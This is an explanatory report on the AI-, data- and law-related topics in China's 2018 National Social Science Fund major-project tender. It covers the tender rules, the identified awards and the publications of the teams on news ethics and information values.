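# AI ethics and law in the 2018 major projects of China's National Social Science Fund

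## How did the 2018 major-project tender work?

The National Social Science Fund of China (NSSFC) is the Chinese state's main source of competitive grants for research in the humanities and social sciences. Its most prestigious grants are the "major projects". A university or institute wins one by bidding, with a large team, on a topic the fund has published. In 2018 the fund put 364 topics out to tender, and a few of them concerned artificial intelligence, data law or the use of data systems in government.

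### The fund and the National Office

The Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party set up the fund in 1986. Since 1991 an office inside the Party's Central Propaganda Department has run it, according to Heike Holbig's *Shifting Ideologics of Research Funding* (2014), a study of the major projects. In 2018 that office took the name National Office for Philosophy and Social Sciences (the National Office). "Philosophy and social sciences" is the official Chinese phrase for the humanities and social sciences. The office reports to a leading group of senior officials, whose chair in 2020 was the Party's propaganda head, Huang Kunming, according to MacroPolo's *More Money for Marxism in China's Social Science Research* (2020). MacroPolo also found that the fund's annual grant spending rose from 1.8 billion yuan in 2015 to 2.6 billion in 2019.

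The National Social Science Fund's grants come from the propaganda system, but the office that awards them funds a wider range of work than that suggests, including editions of medieval inscriptions and studies of minority languages.

The National Office launched the major projects in 2004. Holbig counted about 20 a year at first, about 50 by 2009 and 257 in 2012. The projects differ from the fund's ordinary grants in size and in who writes the title. Bidders are supposed to accept the title worded by the National Office and its leading group, whereas applicants for ordinary grants word their projects freely within a broad theme.

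### From suggestion to tender topic

Some titles, however, start outside the propaganda department. On 3 January 2018 the National Office, still under its old name, called for topic suggestions in *关于征集2018年度国家社科基金重大项目选题的通知* (2018). A leading university under the Ministry of Education could suggest up to eight topics, and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences or a leading provincial research body could suggest up to three. An institution that sent more had to rank them, and reviewers would see only those within the quota.

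Each suggestion needed a form and a justification of about 2,000 characters. The topic had to keep to a "correct political orientation", have a clear research aim and avoid overlap with projects the state already funded at national level. Provincial offices and other intermediaries had until 30 March to collect and forward the suggestions. The National Office then had experts assess them anonymously and vote, and used the results to choose topics for the tender.

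Proposers had no right to the topics they suggested, since they had to agree in advance to open bidding. But they could still win. Chongqing University (2018) reported that Li Yongyi, a professor in its School of Foreign Languages, suggested a multi-volume history of Latin poetry and won the award after the topic entered the tender list. It is unclear how often this happened, but someone who has already written the case for a topic has a head start on rival bidders.

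The final list, *2018年度国家社科基金重大项目招标选题研究方向* (2018), mixes very different subjects. The first seven topics all mention Xi Jinping by name. Later topics include the philosophy of personal identity, local government debt, the archaeology of the Ming Great Wall, marine ranching and the colours of Tang and Song painting. The term "artificial intelligence" (人工智能) appears in only two of the 364 titles, one on news ethics and one on language research, though several others concern big data or "intelligent" systems.

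### The rules for bidders

The National Office opened the bidding on 9 July 2018 with its tender notice, *2018年度国家社会科学基金重大项目招标公告* (2018). The 364 topics covered 26 disciplines. The fund keeps its own review panels for 23 of them, and separate bodies administer the other three (education, art and military studies). Basic theory was to take the largest share, alongside policy research and interdisciplinary work. The National Office would not consider topics that bidders had chosen themselves, and in principle it would make one award per topic.

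Only institutions could bid. Ministries, universities, Party schools, academies of social sciences and military colleges were eligible, and several could bid together if one of them took responsibility. Each team had one chief expert, the equivalent of a principal investigator. The chief expert had to hold a full professorship or equivalent rank, or a senior official post. Someone already leading a major national research project could not bid as chief expert, and a chief expert could not join a second bid, even as an ordinary team member.

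These limits tied one senior scholar to one topic, usually for about five years, so that scholar's name is the best way to trace what a project produced.

A team led by a chief expert normally divided its topic into no more than five sub-projects, each with a single leader of at least associate-professor rank. A sub-project leader could join only one bid in the round, while other members could join two. Projects that compiled large collections of texts or databases could have more sub-projects, a separate budget and further money after an expert review two years in. The National Office warned bidders against overly broad designs and asked them to assess other people's work on the topic as well as their own. It did not prescribe the form of the final product, which could be a set of monographs, an edition of documents or a database, though databases were to be open and for public benefit.

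The 2018 round was paper-based. Bidders filled in a form that the National Office had revised that July and printed it double-sided on A3 sheets. Each bidder's institution checked and stamped the form, and the provincial office (or its counterpart in Beijing) checked it again before sending it on. Online application and review began a year later, with the National Office's *2019年度国家社会科学基金重大项目招标公告* (2019).

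### Review and award

Universities screened proposals before submitting them to the national competition. Sichuan University (2018) had its own experts evaluate proposals, then submitted 22 bids and won five awards. Chongqing University submitted ten and won two. Together they won seven awards from 32 bids, or about 22 per cent, but this is poor evidence for the national rate because it covers only two universities, both of which had already rejected weaker proposals.

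Less is public about what happened inside the review. Bidders could name up to two experts they did not want reviewing their proposal. Holbig, drawing on interviews with Chinese professors, described a first round in which reviewers and applicants did not know each other's names. The discipline's standing panel, about ten senior scholars with good links to the Party and government, then made the final choice, taking into account who the applicants were and where they worked. Some of her interviewees called the long-serving panel members an academic "oligarchy". She was describing the timetable for the fund's yearly grants, which close in February, so the 2018 tender may have differed in detail. Yang and Lin (2025), in *China's Research Funding for the Humanities and Social Sciences*, still list *guanxi*, or personal connections, among the system's entrenched problems.

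After the expert review, there was a period of public notice, and then the leading group gave its approval, according to Liaoning University's *LNU Receives National Social Science Fund on Four Major Projects in 2018* (2018). The National Office published the list of awards on 23 October 2018, according to *Prof. Tong Yufen Granted Major Project of National Social Science Fund* (2018), from the Capital University of Economics and Business in Beijing. It is not clear whether that date marks the start of the public notice or the final approval. Liaoning University announced its awards as approved on 8 November.

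The same Beijing university put the total at 342 awards. So did Zhang (2019), writing for Jinan University in Guangzhou, who added that 16 of them were in journalism and communication. Sichuan University gave 339. The better figure is 342, because two independent reports give it, one of them from the following March. On either count, the National Office funded a team for more than nine in ten of the listed topics, so the selection of topics in the spring did more to decide what China would research than the selection of teams in the autumn.

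Each award received an approval number, which authors cite when they credit the fund. These numbers do not follow the order of the tender list. For example, topic 363, on the history of Chinese medical knowledge, became project 18ZDA175 at Nankai University.

That project's title also changed slightly between the tender and the award. The tender list refers to the "evolution" (演进) of medical knowledge and the formation of modern Chinese medicine. The award title replaces "evolution" with "change" (演变) and puts quotation marks around "Chinese medicine". A historian might make such edits to avoid implying steady progress, or to treat "Chinese medicine" as a category with its own history. Whoever made them, the official wording was not quite as fixed as the rules suggest.

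### What an award was worth

The National Office set the usual grant at 600,000 to 800,000 yuan. Nankai University's research bulletin, *社科简讯* (2018), lists three major projects from the round, and each received 800,000:

| Chief expert | Subject | Approval number | Grant (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao Wanli | Marxist sociology in China | 18ZDA163 | 800,000 |
| Yan Guodong | Translation and study of a Russian history of China | 18ZDA182 | 800,000 |
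| Yu Xinzhong | Chinese medical knowledge since the Song and Yuan dynasties | 18ZDA175 | 800,000 |

*NENU Teachers Successfully Approved the 2018 Major Projects* (2018) reports that two awards at Northeast Normal University totaled 1.6 million yuan, an average of 800,000 yuan each. The top of the range therefore seems to have been a common grant rather than a prize for exceptional bids. Grants of this size also predate 2018, since Nankai University lists major projects at 800,000 yuan from 2013, 2014 and 2015.

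A major-project grant of 800,000 yuan was large by the standards of Chinese social science, four times the value of each of the 35 ordinary grants that Nankai won from the fund in 2018. It was still a modest sum, about $116,000 at MacroPolo's exchange rate. A team that spread it evenly over five years and five sub-projects would have 32,000 yuan a year for each sub-project. That would cover assistants, travel, meetings and books but would not go far towards building or testing AI systems, so it is reasonable to expect mostly articles and monographs from grants of this size.

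Holbig found that leading a project from the fund had become important for a professor's career at China's better universities. Scholars therefore had a reason to bid even on a topic that somebody else had worded, and money was probably not their main motive.

### The political requirements

In the tender notice, the National Office told bidders to take "Xi Jinping Thought on Socialism with Chinese Characteristics for a New Era" as their guide. Their research had to help build academic disciplines and an academic vocabulary "with Chinese characteristics" and serve the work of the Party and the state. Host institutions and chief experts had to check each bid for political direction as well as academic quality. Provincial offices then examined the design, argument, chief expert, team and the team's earlier publications, and forwarded only the bids that passed.

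The same paragraph applied to the bid on Latin poetry and the bid on Xi Jinping's economic thought, so it doesn't show which teams wrote to fit a political line. Political vocabulary in a title is also weak evidence. More than thirty of the 364 titles contain Xi's name or his slogan "new era", but many of these are about subjects such as import policy, land law or basic education, where the slogan indicates little more than when the project began. MacroPolo counted the same markers across all the fund's grants and found that they peaked at about 8 per cent in 2018, just after the Party congress of 2017, and fell to 3.2 per cent by 2020.

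None of the rules prescribed a finding, but some titles implied one. A team that bid on topic 168, the recovery of China's "historical sovereignty" over the South China Sea islands in the twentieth century, could hardly conclude that there had been no such sovereignty to recover. Most titles are more open, and for these the pressure would work mainly by discouraging proposals. A scholar who meant to argue against a central Party policy had little reason to bid, and a university had good reason not to stamp the form. There is no way to count the proposals that were lost as a result.

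Holbig reported that Chinese social scientists had learned to work within such limits. They kept sensitive words out of titles, used history or foreign debates to discuss problems at home, and spoke more freely in small groups than in print. She also found that topics echoing Party slogans had become rarer in the decade to 2013, while topics promoting national history and culture had multiplied. Her evidence stops before most of Xi's time in office, and MacroPolo's figures suggest that topics echoing Party slogans then became more common again for a while. The requirements are therefore good evidence of which questions teams could ask and in what language, but only the teams' publications can show what they concluded.

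### Why AI was on the agenda

On 20 July 2017, less than six months before the call for topic suggestions, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Most of the plan is about technology and industry, but it also covers law and ethics. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council calls for research on civil and criminal responsibility, privacy, property and information security where AI is in use. It also calls for a system to trace decisions and hold people accountable for them, and a code of conduct for designers of AI products.

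The plan called for China to have its first ethical norms and regulations for AI in some areas by 2020, a first set of laws and a capacity to assess AI safety by 2025, and a more comprehensive legal and ethical system by 2030. A five-year project that began at the end of 2018 would finish in late 2023, between the 2020 and 2025 deadlines.

The State Council also wanted more AI in government. It planned "smart courts", where software would help to collect evidence and analyse cases, and systems that would detect shifts in public mood early and help to keep society stable. It called the goal an "intelligent society", where AI is part of daily life and administration. Scholars who studied AI and law in these years were thus working for a state that wanted both to regulate the technology and to use it more widely.

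The National Office did not mention AI in the January call or in the body of the July notice, so the link between the plan and the tender is inferred from timing and subject matter. The inference is fairly safe, because universities were choosing their eight or three suggestions in the first months of 2018, when a topic on AI and law met a published request from the State Council.

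## Which 2018 awards concerned AI, and who won them?

The State Council had asked for research on AI law and ethics, but only two titles in the 2018 tender contain the words "artificial intelligence". Of these, only topic 307, on news ethics and regulations, is about ethics or law. Topic 286 combines language research for brain science and AI with a corpus (a structured collection of language samples) from people with mental disorders. No title contains "algorithm" (算法) or "robot" (机器人), and no topic was simply "AI ethics", "AI law" or "intelligent society".

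A keyword count can't show which awards concerned AI, because wider search terms also match projects on other subjects. "Big data" (大数据) appears in twelve titles on the National Office's list, including ones on mineral security, air pollution and ancient Chinese literature. "Intelligent" (智能) appears in five, one of which is about new materials for smart manufacturing.

### What counts as AI-related

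Under a better test, a topic qualifies if its title points to AI, or to the data systems and software that go with it, and its research question is about the technology's effects, the rules for it or its use in government. A topic fails if researchers would merely use data analysis to study something else.

Seven topics concern AI, about 2 per cent of the list. Four of them are among the 25 or so law topics, so AI was much more prominent in law than in the tender as a whole.

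Some of these topics concern AI more clearly than others. Topic 107 refers only to "modern technology" in judicial reform, but in 2018 that would naturally have included the "smart courts" the State Council was planning. Topic 106, on legal safeguards for the internet economy, is the weakest case. Its title mentions neither data nor intelligence. It qualifies only because online platforms rely heavily on automated systems, and a stricter reader would exclude it.

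Three other topics come close to AI but are left out here. Topic 98 would use big data to sort out the points in dispute in civil lawsuits and to assess the quality of civil-code legislation. Topic 117 would apply big-data analysis to international investment arbitration. In both, data is mainly a method. Topic 308 is harder to leave out because it would use big data to map public opinion on social networks and would look for ways to steer it. Its main subject is online opinion, but the distinction between it and topic 93, on "intelligent" social governance, is slight.

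Topics 286 and 36 are borderline for a different reason. Both belong in a broad count of AI research, but neither title concerns ethics, law or government. Topic 36 is about the logic of natural-language understanding and "symbol grounding", the problem of how the symbols a computer handles could come to mean anything. It is effectively philosophy of AI, though it isn't called that. The winners of both topics are unconfirmed.

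### The awards

| Group | Topic | Title | Chief expert and university | Approval number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and values | 306 | Guiding information values in the intelligent age (智能时代的信息价值观引领研究) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Ethics and values | 307 | News ethics and regulations in the age of AI (人工智能时代的新闻伦理与法规) | Lin Aijun, Jinan University | 18ZDA308 |
| Law | 104 | A legislative plan for big data (大数据法制立法方案研究) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
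| Law | 105 | Personal data protection and the system of data rights in the big-data era (大数据时代个人数据保护与数据权利体系研究) | Probably Peng Chengxin, Shanghai Jiao Tong University | 18ZDA145 |
| Law | 105 | Same title, second award | Probably Cheng Xiao, Tsinghua University | 18ZDA146 |
| Law | 106 | Legal safeguards for the internet economy (互联网经济的法治保障研究) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Law | 107 | Difficulties and paths in combining judicial reform with modern technology (深化司法体制改革和现代科技应用相结合的难点与路径研究) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
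| Society | 93 | Monitoring, assessment and response strategies for intelligent social governance based on big data (基于大数据的智能化社会治理监测、评估与应对策略研究) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The evidence is strongest for Lin Aijun's award. Zhang names Lin as the project's leader and describes a meeting at Jinan University in March 2019 where Lin presented the project's design to outside experts. The audience included scholars of journalism, law, computer science and psychology.

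The evidence on topic 105 comes from funding credits. Peng Chengxin and Yang Siyi's 2020 article on rights over data, information and privacy, *论数据、信息与隐私的权利层次与体系建构*, credits a major project with the exact title of topic 105 and the number 18ZDA145. Cheng Xiao's 2020 article on personal information in China's Civil Code, *我国《民法典》个人信息保护制度的创新与发展*, credits a project with the same title but the number 18ZDA146.

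The difference is more likely to reflect two parallel awards than a misprint in one of the articles. The authors work at different universities, and the numbers are consecutive, as they would be if the National Office had numbered two winners of one topic together. The rules also allowed a second award, because the National Office's tender notice limited each topic to one only "in principle". Why the office would have made an exception is unknown. Perhaps the reviewers could not choose between two strong bids, or the office wanted more than one view on a subject that legislators were about to deal with.

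Peng and Cheng each probably led the project he credits. Both are full professors, as a chief expert normally had to be. Peng was also deputy dean of his law school, and his co-author was a graduate of the school rather than a senior colleague. But neither credit names the chief expert, and ordinary team members also credit their projects, so a record of the award would be better evidence.

Topic 93's title is ambiguous in Chinese. It could mean monitoring and assessing governance that already uses intelligent systems, in which case the team would evaluate the state's tools, or using intelligent systems to monitor society, in which case the team would help design those tools.

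### The unconfirmed topics

The National Office made 342 awards from a list of 364 topics, so a topic with an unconfirmed entry was probably still funded.

The assumption that awards and topics matched one to one needs a small correction. Topic 105 seems to have produced two awards. Peking University Law School's list of grants for 2019 includes project 18ZDA147, led by Ye Jingyi, on the social integration of disabled people. No title on the tender list resembles it, so the National Office either changed a title heavily after the tender or added a project from elsewhere. It would take fifteen such cases to bring the share of funded topics below nine in ten.

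If each of the five unconfirmed topics in the table had a 90 to 94 per cent chance of being awarded, and the outcomes were independent, the chance that all five were awarded would be about 60 to 75 per cent. It would not be surprising if one had gone unawarded, though three would be unlikely.

The evidence that topic 306 was funded is slightly stronger. Zhang counted 16 awards in journalism and communication, but the list has only eleven topics in that section, 302 to 312. Some of the awards were therefore for topics elsewhere in the list, such as Jinan University's second journalism award, which was for topic 15, on the history of the Party's propaganda work. Even so, with this many awards in the field, probably few of the section's own topics went unfunded.

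### Similar titles from other calls

Other Chinese funders that year offered topics with roughly the plain titles missing from the tender. The Ministry of Education's list for its major projects, *2018年度教育部哲学社会科学研究重大课题攻关项目招标课题指南* (2018), includes "philosophical reflection on artificial intelligence" as topic 13. The Ministry of Justice offered "the legal regulation of artificial intelligence" as topic 16 in *2018年度国家法治与法学理论研究项目课题指南* (2018). It ranked this as a general topic, below a key topic on legislation for big data and network security.

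The China Law Society, the official national association for legal scholars and practitioners, used the term closest in meaning to "intelligent society". Topic 11 in *中国法学会2018年度部级法学研究课题指南* (2018) is about dealing with crime in a "smart society" (智慧社会).

These grants are easy to confuse with the fund's, especially because the Ministry of Education also calls its largest grants "major". The approval number is the quickest way to tell them apart. A number beginning with 18ZDA belongs to one of the fund's 2018 major projects, while the ministry's begin with 18JZD. For example, Peking University Law School lists 18JZD040, a comparison of Chinese and American cyberspace governance, under Yi Jiming. The same list shows the codes for the fund's smaller law grants, which are 18AFX for key projects, 18BFX for general projects and 18CFX for projects reserved for younger scholars.

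The NSSFC funded AI research outside the tender. Song Baozhen (2020), in *智慧社会背景下司法治理的理念转变与实践创新*, credits project 18BFX008, a general grant for research on AI in judicial decisions. Song argues that courts that rely too heavily on data and algorithms become less able to carry out policy and guide values. The grant's subject is close to that of topic 107, so the fund was already supporting work on AI in the courts, whether or not anyone won the larger award.

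Counting AI projects by title also misses work funded under titles that don't mention AI. In *智能互联网时代的法律变革*, Ma Changshan (2018), a professor at the East China University of Political Science and Law, argues that AI and connected devices will force deep changes in the law. He expects new ideas of justice for data, code and algorithms, new forms of regulation through software, and a shift in the balance between public power and private rights. A special NSSFC call for research on the 2017 Party congress funded the work, under a project title about putting social governance on a legal footing.

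The fund's separate tender for the arts, *2018年度国家社会科学基金艺术学重大项目招标选题* (2018), had 27 topics, and none mentions AI. The nearest are on digital media art, the merging of film with games, and "high-dimensional" art theory in the age of big data.

The fund also commissions some major projects directly. Nankai University received one in 2018 on the Chinese tradition of teaching through poetry, worth 2 million yuan and numbered 18@ZH026. If the numbers run in sequence, the fund made at least 26 such commissions that year, and one of the others may have been about AI.

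### The group in proportion

Major projects were a small part of what the fund spent on AI. Wuhan University Library (2021), in *人文社科领域人工智能研究论文及基金项目分析*, counted 232 AI-related NSSFC projects from 2017 to 2021:

| Type of project | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 16 | 7% |
| Key | 14 | 6% |
| General | 144 | 62% |
| Youth | 58 | 25% |

The fund had not yet announced its 2021 major projects, so the 16 projects come from four rounds, an average of four a year. The library does not explain how it decided which projects were about AI, so it is hard to compare 2018 with that average. If the library counted only titles containing "artificial intelligence", the 2018 tender offered just two topics, about half the average. Under the broader definition used here, the tender could have produced eight awards. The library's total gives a fair idea of how many AI projects the fund supported, but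 it can't be used to confirm any entry in the table of awards.

Its figures on timing are more useful. Chinese journal articles on AI in the humanities and social sciences increased quickly after the State Council published its plan in July 2017. Funded projects increased more slowly, then jumped in 2020. Scholars could write an article within months, but a project had to wait for a yearly call, review and approval. The 2018 awards came before the jump, when a team working on AI ethics or data law had few large projects to compare itself with.

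The fund had already put the subject out to tender in 2017. The first 38 topics on that year's list include ethical limits on exploiting information in a big-data environment (topic 29), a formal grammar for AI (35) and the philosophy of the "intelligence revolution" (36). In philosophy, the 2017 tender addressed AI more directly, since none of the 2018 philosophy titles mentions AI or intelligence. The rule against overlap with existing national projects may be part of the reason, since a general project on the philosophy of AI would have been hard to distinguish from topic 36. A proposal on data rights or news ethics would have been less likely to overlap.

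The Ministry of Science and Technology planned to spend far more on AI technology. For 2018 it planned 870 million yuan for 16 research tasks in AI theory, core technologies, sensors and chips, or about 54 million yuan per task on average, according to *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南* (2018). Eight NSSFC awards at 800,000 yuan each would total 6.4 million yuan, less than 1 per cent of the ministry's figure. At that rate, all 342 major projects, from archaeology to sport, would cost about 274 million yuan.

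Engineering costs more than legal or ethical research, so the funding gap is a poor measure of how much the state cared about either. One of the general aims of the ministry's programme was to deal properly with the new problems AI might bring. But its three technical directions were about building AI, and much smaller grants funded most of the work on rules and values.

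## What did the teams on news ethics and information values publish?

Lin Aijun's project on news ethics and regulations in the age of AI formally launched at Jinan University on 16 and 17 March 2019. According to Zhang, the outside experts praised her design and suggested ways to develop its core concepts further.

The launch's guest list is more informative than any praise in the host's account, because hosts nearly always report praise. The guests included Sun Xupei, a former director of the journalism institute at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and Chen Changfeng of Tsinghua University. Chen sat on the national panel that appraises journalism as an academic discipline and was probably leading her own major project, on information values. Lin's team met again the next afternoon to work through the experts' comments.

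In *智媒传播中信息价值开发的伦理风险及综合治理*, submitted in June 2020, Lin Aijun and doctoral student Chen Yixin (2020) ask what can go wrong when media, companies and governments use AI to get value out of information. They use "value" broadly, to cover information that helps someone choose, changes someone's preferences or lets an organisation plan. The paper credits the project by title and number. It is a conceptual essay, with no data of its own and no measurement of any algorithm. Most of its examples come from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, and surprisingly few are about newsrooms.

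### The health code

The best-known example is the health code, which Hangzhou introduced first. The system collected a person's identity, health and travel history, checked them automatically and returned a colour. People with a green code could move about normally. Those with a yellow code had to quarantine at home for seven days and those with a red code for fourteen, and both groups had to report their health every day. The rest of the country soon adopted the idea, so that people could declare their details once and have other places recognise the result.

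Lin and Chen Yixin treat the code as a success that simplified data collection and spared people much tedious work. They are equally positive about a Baidu telephone robot that called people in quarantine. It could supposedly recognise a person's sex, age, health and personality by voice, and adjust its advice accordingly. The claim that it could infer health or personality from a voice is a strong one, and they offer no evidence of how often the robot was right.

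They acknowledge that such systems conflict with consent. Normally, they write, people have a right to know why their data is being collected and how it will be used, and must agree first. They make an exception for epidemic control because it concerns the public interest and the health of the population, so individual rights should give way to public responsibility. They don't explain further, but presumably they mean that a person who refuses to reveal an infection puts others at risk, and that letting anyone refuse would defeat the purpose of the systems.

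The exception seems to cover collection more than later use. Lin and Chen Yixin say that people accepted reasonable collection during the pandemic but often did not know which institutions used their data afterwards, or for what. Their most specific criticism of a government measure concerns a notice from China's internet regulator on personal data in the pandemic. The notice barred companies and organisations from citing epidemic control to collect personal information unless health authorities had lawfully authorised them. But it did not specify how much information an authorised body could take, which in their view left room for invasions of privacy and for discrimination.

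They don't say when the exception should end, or how to tell whether a less intrusive system would have worked. They mention proportionality, the principle that a restriction should go no further than its purpose requires, but only when describing European law. They also don't return to the health code after they turn from the benefits of AI to its risks. It would have been a good test of their argument, since a wrong yellow code could keep a healthy person at home for a week. That person would want to know which data had produced the colour and who could correct it.

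### Four risks

Lin and Chen Yixin begin their list of risks with algorithmic bias. People design algorithms for a purpose, so the designers' preferences and interests enter at the start. Most users can't inspect the result. The data may also be incomplete, false or of unknown origin. They add that prejudice against people from Wuhan, where the outbreak was worst, made data collection less fair.

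Most of this is plausible, and researchers elsewhere have documented biased algorithms, but the paper adds little evidence. It attributes repeated errors in epidemic data to opaque algorithms without identifying any of these errors. It also puts rumours and fake news under the same heading, although people can spread both without a biased algorithm.

The next risk, misuse of information, covers leaks, distorted data, online clutter and breaches of intellectual property. The paper illustrates it with genome records of the new coronavirus, 55 of which were public by 10 February 2020. The 31 from before 22 January came from China, and the 24 from after that date came from abroad. Lin and Chen Yixin attribute the pause in Chinese releases largely to weak management of intellectual property and widespread misuse of information. They also describe a case in which a professor's team shared its data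 on the virus, and a team at another university used the data and published first without contacting the first team.

That story makes their explanation possible, but a single dispute is weak evidence of how a whole country's laboratories behaved. The paper does not discuss three other possibilities. Officials might have restricted releases. Laboratories might have been too busy with patients' samples to prepare data for publication. They might also have been slow to upload it, since the count stops less than three weeks after the pause began.

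The remedy is also doubtful, because a stronger right to exclude other users might lead to less sharing. A scientist who fears losing credit needs a rule that rewards whoever shares data first. The paper notes the conflict between free sharing and restricted use but doesn't say how to settle it.

The third risk is unclear ownership of data. Phones, wearable devices and hospital systems collect data about people, often without their knowledge, and those people rarely own it. The paper usefully lists the kinds of data involved, from medical records and medicine purchases to fitness tracker readings, but it doesn't explain what ownership would let a patient do. Ownership could include a right to sell one's records or a right to have them deleted, for instance, and someone worried about privacy might want only the second.

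Lin and Chen Yixin treat the last risk, privacy, more carefully. They point out that information found in a public place is not automatically public, and that personal data covers much more than private matters. They describe patients who were shunned after their medical details became public, and others whose records were sold to drug companies and online shops, which led to nuisance contacts and fraud. They conclude that neither anonymity nor consent is enough to protect people, because organisations can store data permanently and combine it with other data.

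### Data rules and the medical robot

The paper proposes three remedies: rules for managing information, "responsible innovation" and "constructive news". For the rules, Lin and Chen Yixin look mainly to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They like that it gives individuals rights, such as correcting, deleting or transferring their data, and gives companies duties, such as reporting leaks. China had no comprehensive privacy law when they were writing, and its Personal Information Protection Law came in 2021.

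They also mention a proposal by Amitai and Oren Etzioni for "oversight algorithms". A separate program, controlled by a third party, would monitor the program in use and warn when it broke the rules. This could help with systems that are too fast or complicated for people to check by hand. But somebody would still have to check that the oversight program was sound, and the paper doesn't discuss who that should be.

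Responsible innovation is a European approach to new technology that asks developers to deal with social and ethical effects while they are still designing a product. Lin and Chen Yixin take its four steps from the British scholar Richard Owen. They don't follow one product through all four, but the medical robot they discuss elsewhere in the paper can serve as an illustration:

1. **Anticipation.** Developers identify possible harms and keep the risks within acceptable limits. For the robot, these would include misreading a patient's information and giving a wrong diagnosis.
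2. **Reflection.** Developers check that the project complies with the relevant rules. A hospital would need to know, for example, whether it could lawfully let the robot handle patients' records.
3. **Deliberation.** Developers talk to the people with a stake in the project to learn about uncertain effects. Here that would mean at least patients, nurses and doctors.
4. **Response.** Developers review the project and look beyond it to its effects on society and ethics. If the robot did worse with elderly patients, the hospital would change it or stop using it.

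The paper's version of reflection is narrow, because a robot can comply with every rule and still be built on a bad assumption, such as that patients will fully describe their symptoms to a machine. Its account of deliberation refers to uncertain effects on nature, which suggests that the summary comes from work on physical experiments and has not been fully adapted to software.

For the design, Lin and Chen Yixin use value-sensitive design, a method associated with the American researcher Batya Friedman. It aims to build values such as privacy, fairness, safety, dignity and informed consent into a technology from the start. This time they apply the method to the medical robot themselves, in three stages. In the conceptual stage, designers decide which values the robot should respect. In the empirical stage, they gather information to check whether those values are needed and to guide the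 next stage. In the technical stage, they compare the robot's behaviour with the chosen values, then remove what conflicts and improve what fits.

This is a sensible way to organise a project, and it is more specific than a general call for ethical AI. But the three stages don't determine which value should take priority when two conflict. For example, a robot that shares a patient's record with every clinic may be safer but less private. The technical stage also assumes that designers can recognise a violation, which is fairly easy for a leaked record but much harder for an affront to dignity.

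Lin and Chen Yixin also ask whether the designer, the user or the robot is liable if the robot misdiagnoses someone. They later give a partial answer, that those who use algorithms should consider the risks in advance and bear the necessary legal responsibility. They do not say how much of that responsibility the designer should share.

### Constructive news

The remaining remedy, constructive news, is the only one mainly about journalism. The movement began in Europe and the United States. Its supporters think that constant bad news without solutions leaves audiences with "compassion fatigue", and they want reporters to cover possible responses to a problem along with the problem. Lin and Chen Yixin hope constructive news will restore trust in a digital society full of false and confusing information.

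In their version, the media should observe society independently, do more investigative reporting and supervise the work of government. The media should also guide public opinion in a positive direction, report moving stories from the front line of the epidemic and spread "positive energy", a phrase Chinese officials use for uplifting messages. They also want the media to use AI to analyse opinion about possible outbreaks in neighbouring countries, partly to give China more influence over the international discussion.

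Lin and Chen Yixin do not reconcile these two roles. They come closest in saying that reporters should help the government and the public communicate so that problems get solved. This works when officials want to hear about a problem, such as a hospital that has run out of masks. It doesn't help a reporter who finds that officials concealed the shortage. An accurate report would then make readers angry, and the paper has no rule for choosing between scrutiny and a positive mood.

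Constructive news also has little to do with the four risks. Better reporting might correct a rumour or expose a company that sells medical records, but it can't settle who owns the records. The paper's main strength is that it brings together problems that scholars in several fields were discussing separately. It also shows that a team on news ethics was working on questions well beyond news. It is much less useful to an editor deciding whether to use a recommendation algorithm.

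### The project on information values

Topic 306 on the National Office's list, "guiding information values in the intelligent age", also received an award. Chen Changfeng, then a professor and executive deputy dean at Tsinghua's School of Journalism and Communication, credits a major project with that exact title, numbered 18ZDA307, in a 2021 article. At least two later articles she co-wrote credit the same number, so she is probably the chief expert, though none of the credits names one. The approval number is easy to confuse with Lin's project, which is topic 307 on the list.

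Chen Changfeng (2021), in *数据主义之于新闻传播*, examines how "dataism" affects journalism. The columnist David Brooks used the word in 2013 for a growing confidence in data as a guide to the world. The historian Yuval Noah Harari later described a stronger form, in which everything, including human life, is data processing and the free flow of information is the highest good. Chen mainly objects to placing information's right to flow freely above human rights, because people would then lose the right to keep anything private.

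Like Lin and Chen Yixin's paper, the article is conceptual, but its examples are closer to reporters' daily work. British statistics on free school meals seemed to show that poor children had equal opportunities in basic education. The *Financial Times* measured poverty by neighbourhood instead and found that poor children outside London had not shared in the improvement. Chen Changfeng uses the case to argue that data needs interpretation before it can support a news story. She makes a similar point about Google's automatic search suggestions, which the company defended by saying they reflected what its users collectively wanted to know. Pranksters could produce the same suggestions by repeating a search, so a reporter who treated them as public opinion might be reporting a hoax.

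Another example is less convincing. Chen Changfeng tried a BBC calculator that estimates how long people will live. For Chinese users it gave 78 years at ages 20 to 24, 79 at 25 to 29, 78 again at 30 to 34, 82 at 55 to 59 and 84 at 65 to 69. She took these differences as a sign that the data or the algorithm was faulty. But a sound calculator should produce most of this rise, because people who have reached 65 have already survived earlier risks and will, on average, die at a later age than people who are now 20. Only the dip at 30 to 34 looks odd, and rounding could turn a very small difference into a full year. The example still supports her larger point that numbers need interpretation, because the rise with age can be mistaken for an error.

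She concludes that journalists should use data and algorithms as tools but keep human welfare as the basis of their values. They should also ask who collected the data, who controls it and what has been left out. She notes that networks may look decentralised while platform owners hold most of the power.

Nearly all of her examples of failure are foreign, including Google, Facebook and predictive policing in Chicago. This may only be because most of the literature she was reading is in English. It also fits the habit Holbig described of Chinese scholars using foreign debates to approach problems at home. Either way, it is unclear from the article how well the criticism applies to platforms in China.

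Huang Yangkun, Shi Wen and Chen Changfeng (2024), in *智能算法如何重构新闻价值?*, tested whether recommendation algorithms change "news value", meaning the qualities that make an event worth reporting. Scholars had often said that they do, but there had been little empirical work. The team audited a leading Chinese short-video platform with simulated users. In this kind of test, researchers set up accounts that behave in planned ways and compare what the platform recommends to each, which they can do without access to the company's code.

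Huang and colleagues compared the news videos that appeared in different situations. The videos differed significantly in timeliness, novelty, closeness to the user, prominence and importance, and in the direction and strength of their emotion. The team calls these qualities "elastic" because they grew stronger or weaker with the algorithm and the user's preferences. These results suggest that the platform and the user's own behaviour, as well as an editor's idea of what matters, influence the news that reaches a user. The team thinks some of the shifts could overturn what journalists and audiences in China understand by news.

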